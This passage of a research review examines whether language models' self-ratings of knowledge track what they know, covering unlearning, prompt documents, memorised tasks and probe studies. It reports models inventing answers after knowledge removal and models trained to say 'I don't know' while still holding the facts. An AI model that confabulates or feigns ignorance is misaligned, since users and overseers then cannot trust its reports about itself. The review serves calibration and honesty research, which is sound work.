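| Knowledge removed with RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |

RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the topics it should forget. Gu and colleagues found that it removed the knowledge effectively, but the models admitted ignorance no more often and tended to invent answers instead. In multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option, their use of that option rose only from 3.30 to 8.79 percent. ReVa, the researchers' own method, pushes the model's activity on forgotten topics towards the pattern seen when it declines to answer.

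The opposite failure also occurred, with the self-report changing while most of the knowledge remained. When the researchers trained the original models to say "I don't know" about these topics, the models often did so but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about them. Training like this can make a model appear honest about gaps in its knowledge when it has only learned which topics call for the phrase.

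Some unlearning methods also seemed to succeed only because models favored the last answer option, which was always "I don't know". The models chose it very often, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when the researchers put that sentence in its place. When the researchers shuffled the positions, one such model chose "I don't know" 19.24 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected by chance.

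Removing knowledge is a less clean test than teaching it, however, because removal is hard to confirm. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) sets a demanding standard, under which a model should be as uncertain about a removed fact as one that never learned it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that a model may still hold related facts, even ones it is unsure of, that support the deleted one, and that ignoring them makes the removal look more complete than it is. RMU may also leave a model in a state unlike ordinary ignorance, so the model's failure to report gaps doesn't show how an undamaged model would treat a fact it never learned.

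These failures may occur because the parts of a model that produce a rating are largely separate from the parts that retrieve facts. *Wired for Overconfidence* supports this for stated confidence in small models, where adjusting only ten components greatly improved calibration. If so, changing what a model can retrieve might barely change its rating.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

The simplest way to change what a model can answer is to give it a document. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested how this affects P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model can answer a question. When they asked the largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18 percent. When they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78 percent. Average P(IK) also rose across a large set of trivia questions, and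 it rose more with shorter articles, in which the answer is presumably easier to find.

P(IK) was trained only on questions without documents, so it couldn't have learned from training that documents make questions easier. But the articles repeated names and phrases from the questions, which could have raised P(IK) by making the questions look more familiar. Measuring P(IK) again after removing only the sentence containing the answer from each article would have separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the repeated wording.

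The researchers came closer to such a control with maths word problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a worked solution. It was lower with flawed solutions than with good ones, although the flawed ones still partly misled the model, and it fell when the solution belonged to a different problem. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the rise. This is some of the best evidence that a measure of confidence can respond to a change in what a model can answer. However, P(IK) comes from an added output, and the new information was in the prompt. A stated percentage might not respond the same way to a change in what the model remembers.

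### Memorised problems and claimed ability

A model might also overrate its ability because it has memorised solutions to particular problems. *Mirage of Mastery* presents evidence for this from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of four technical fields, each model wrote 34 tasks that it considered difficult but feasible, then confirmed that it could do them. The researchers made three altered versions of each task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent.

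Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 46 percent of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79 percent each. The researchers concluded that the models had been confident because they had memorised solutions, and lost that confidence when the tasks looked different.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the researchers neither measured nor controlled what the models had memorised. The models wrote the tasks themselves, and changing the language or the terms may have made some tasks harder or incoherent. The researchers checked only a tenth of the tasks by hand.

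The selection of tasks also made a fall in confidence likely. Every original task had already passed a feasibility check. If a model's judgements are partly random, some tasks will pass by luck, and later judgements will be less favourable even if the tasks stay the same. The final prompt also differed from the earlier check by asking for a solution as well as a verdict. Giving the models the unaltered tasks with the final prompt would show how much of the fall came from the alterations.

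A direct test would be to train a model on the solutions to randomly chosen problems, then give it new variants of those problems and of others it hadn't seen. If memorisation inflates self-ratings, the model's ratings on variants of the trained problems would rise more than its success at solving them.

### Whether asking changes what the rating measures

All these experiments assume that asking for a rating doesn't change what the rating is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this assumption for four emotional states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn they asked the model to rate a state from 0 to 9, and used probes of its internal activity to measure the same state before and after the question.

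Asking for the rating shifted the probe's measurement by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much, so the shift didn't depend on asking about feelings. Where ratings and probes had a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings when measured before the question and 13.6 percent when measured after it.

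The ratings were also seldom specific to the state in the question. A rating was more closely related to the probe for the same state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's rating of itself was related almost as closely to its rating of how the *user* seemed as to its rating of how the assistant seemed.

Yet the ratings did have causes inside the models. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model's activity along the direction for a state, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. This complicates the causal account of validity, because a rating can respond to one attribute and respond as much or more to several others. A study that teaches a model facts therefore also needs ratings of untaught facts for comparison, even if ratings clearly respond to the teaching.

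These results concern affective states and may not carry over to knowledge. A question can change a model's momentary activity, but it doesn't remove a fact from the weights. Kumaran and colleagues' activation experiments also found that an assessment of the answer was already present before any request for a rating. But the warning applies to studies that use probes to validate self-ratings of knowledge. A probe that reads the activity just before the model gives its rating may partly be reading the rating itself, so its agreement with the rating is weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand. Researchers can guard against this by reading the probe before they ask for the rating, and by adding a neutral question in the same format, such as how long the last answer was.
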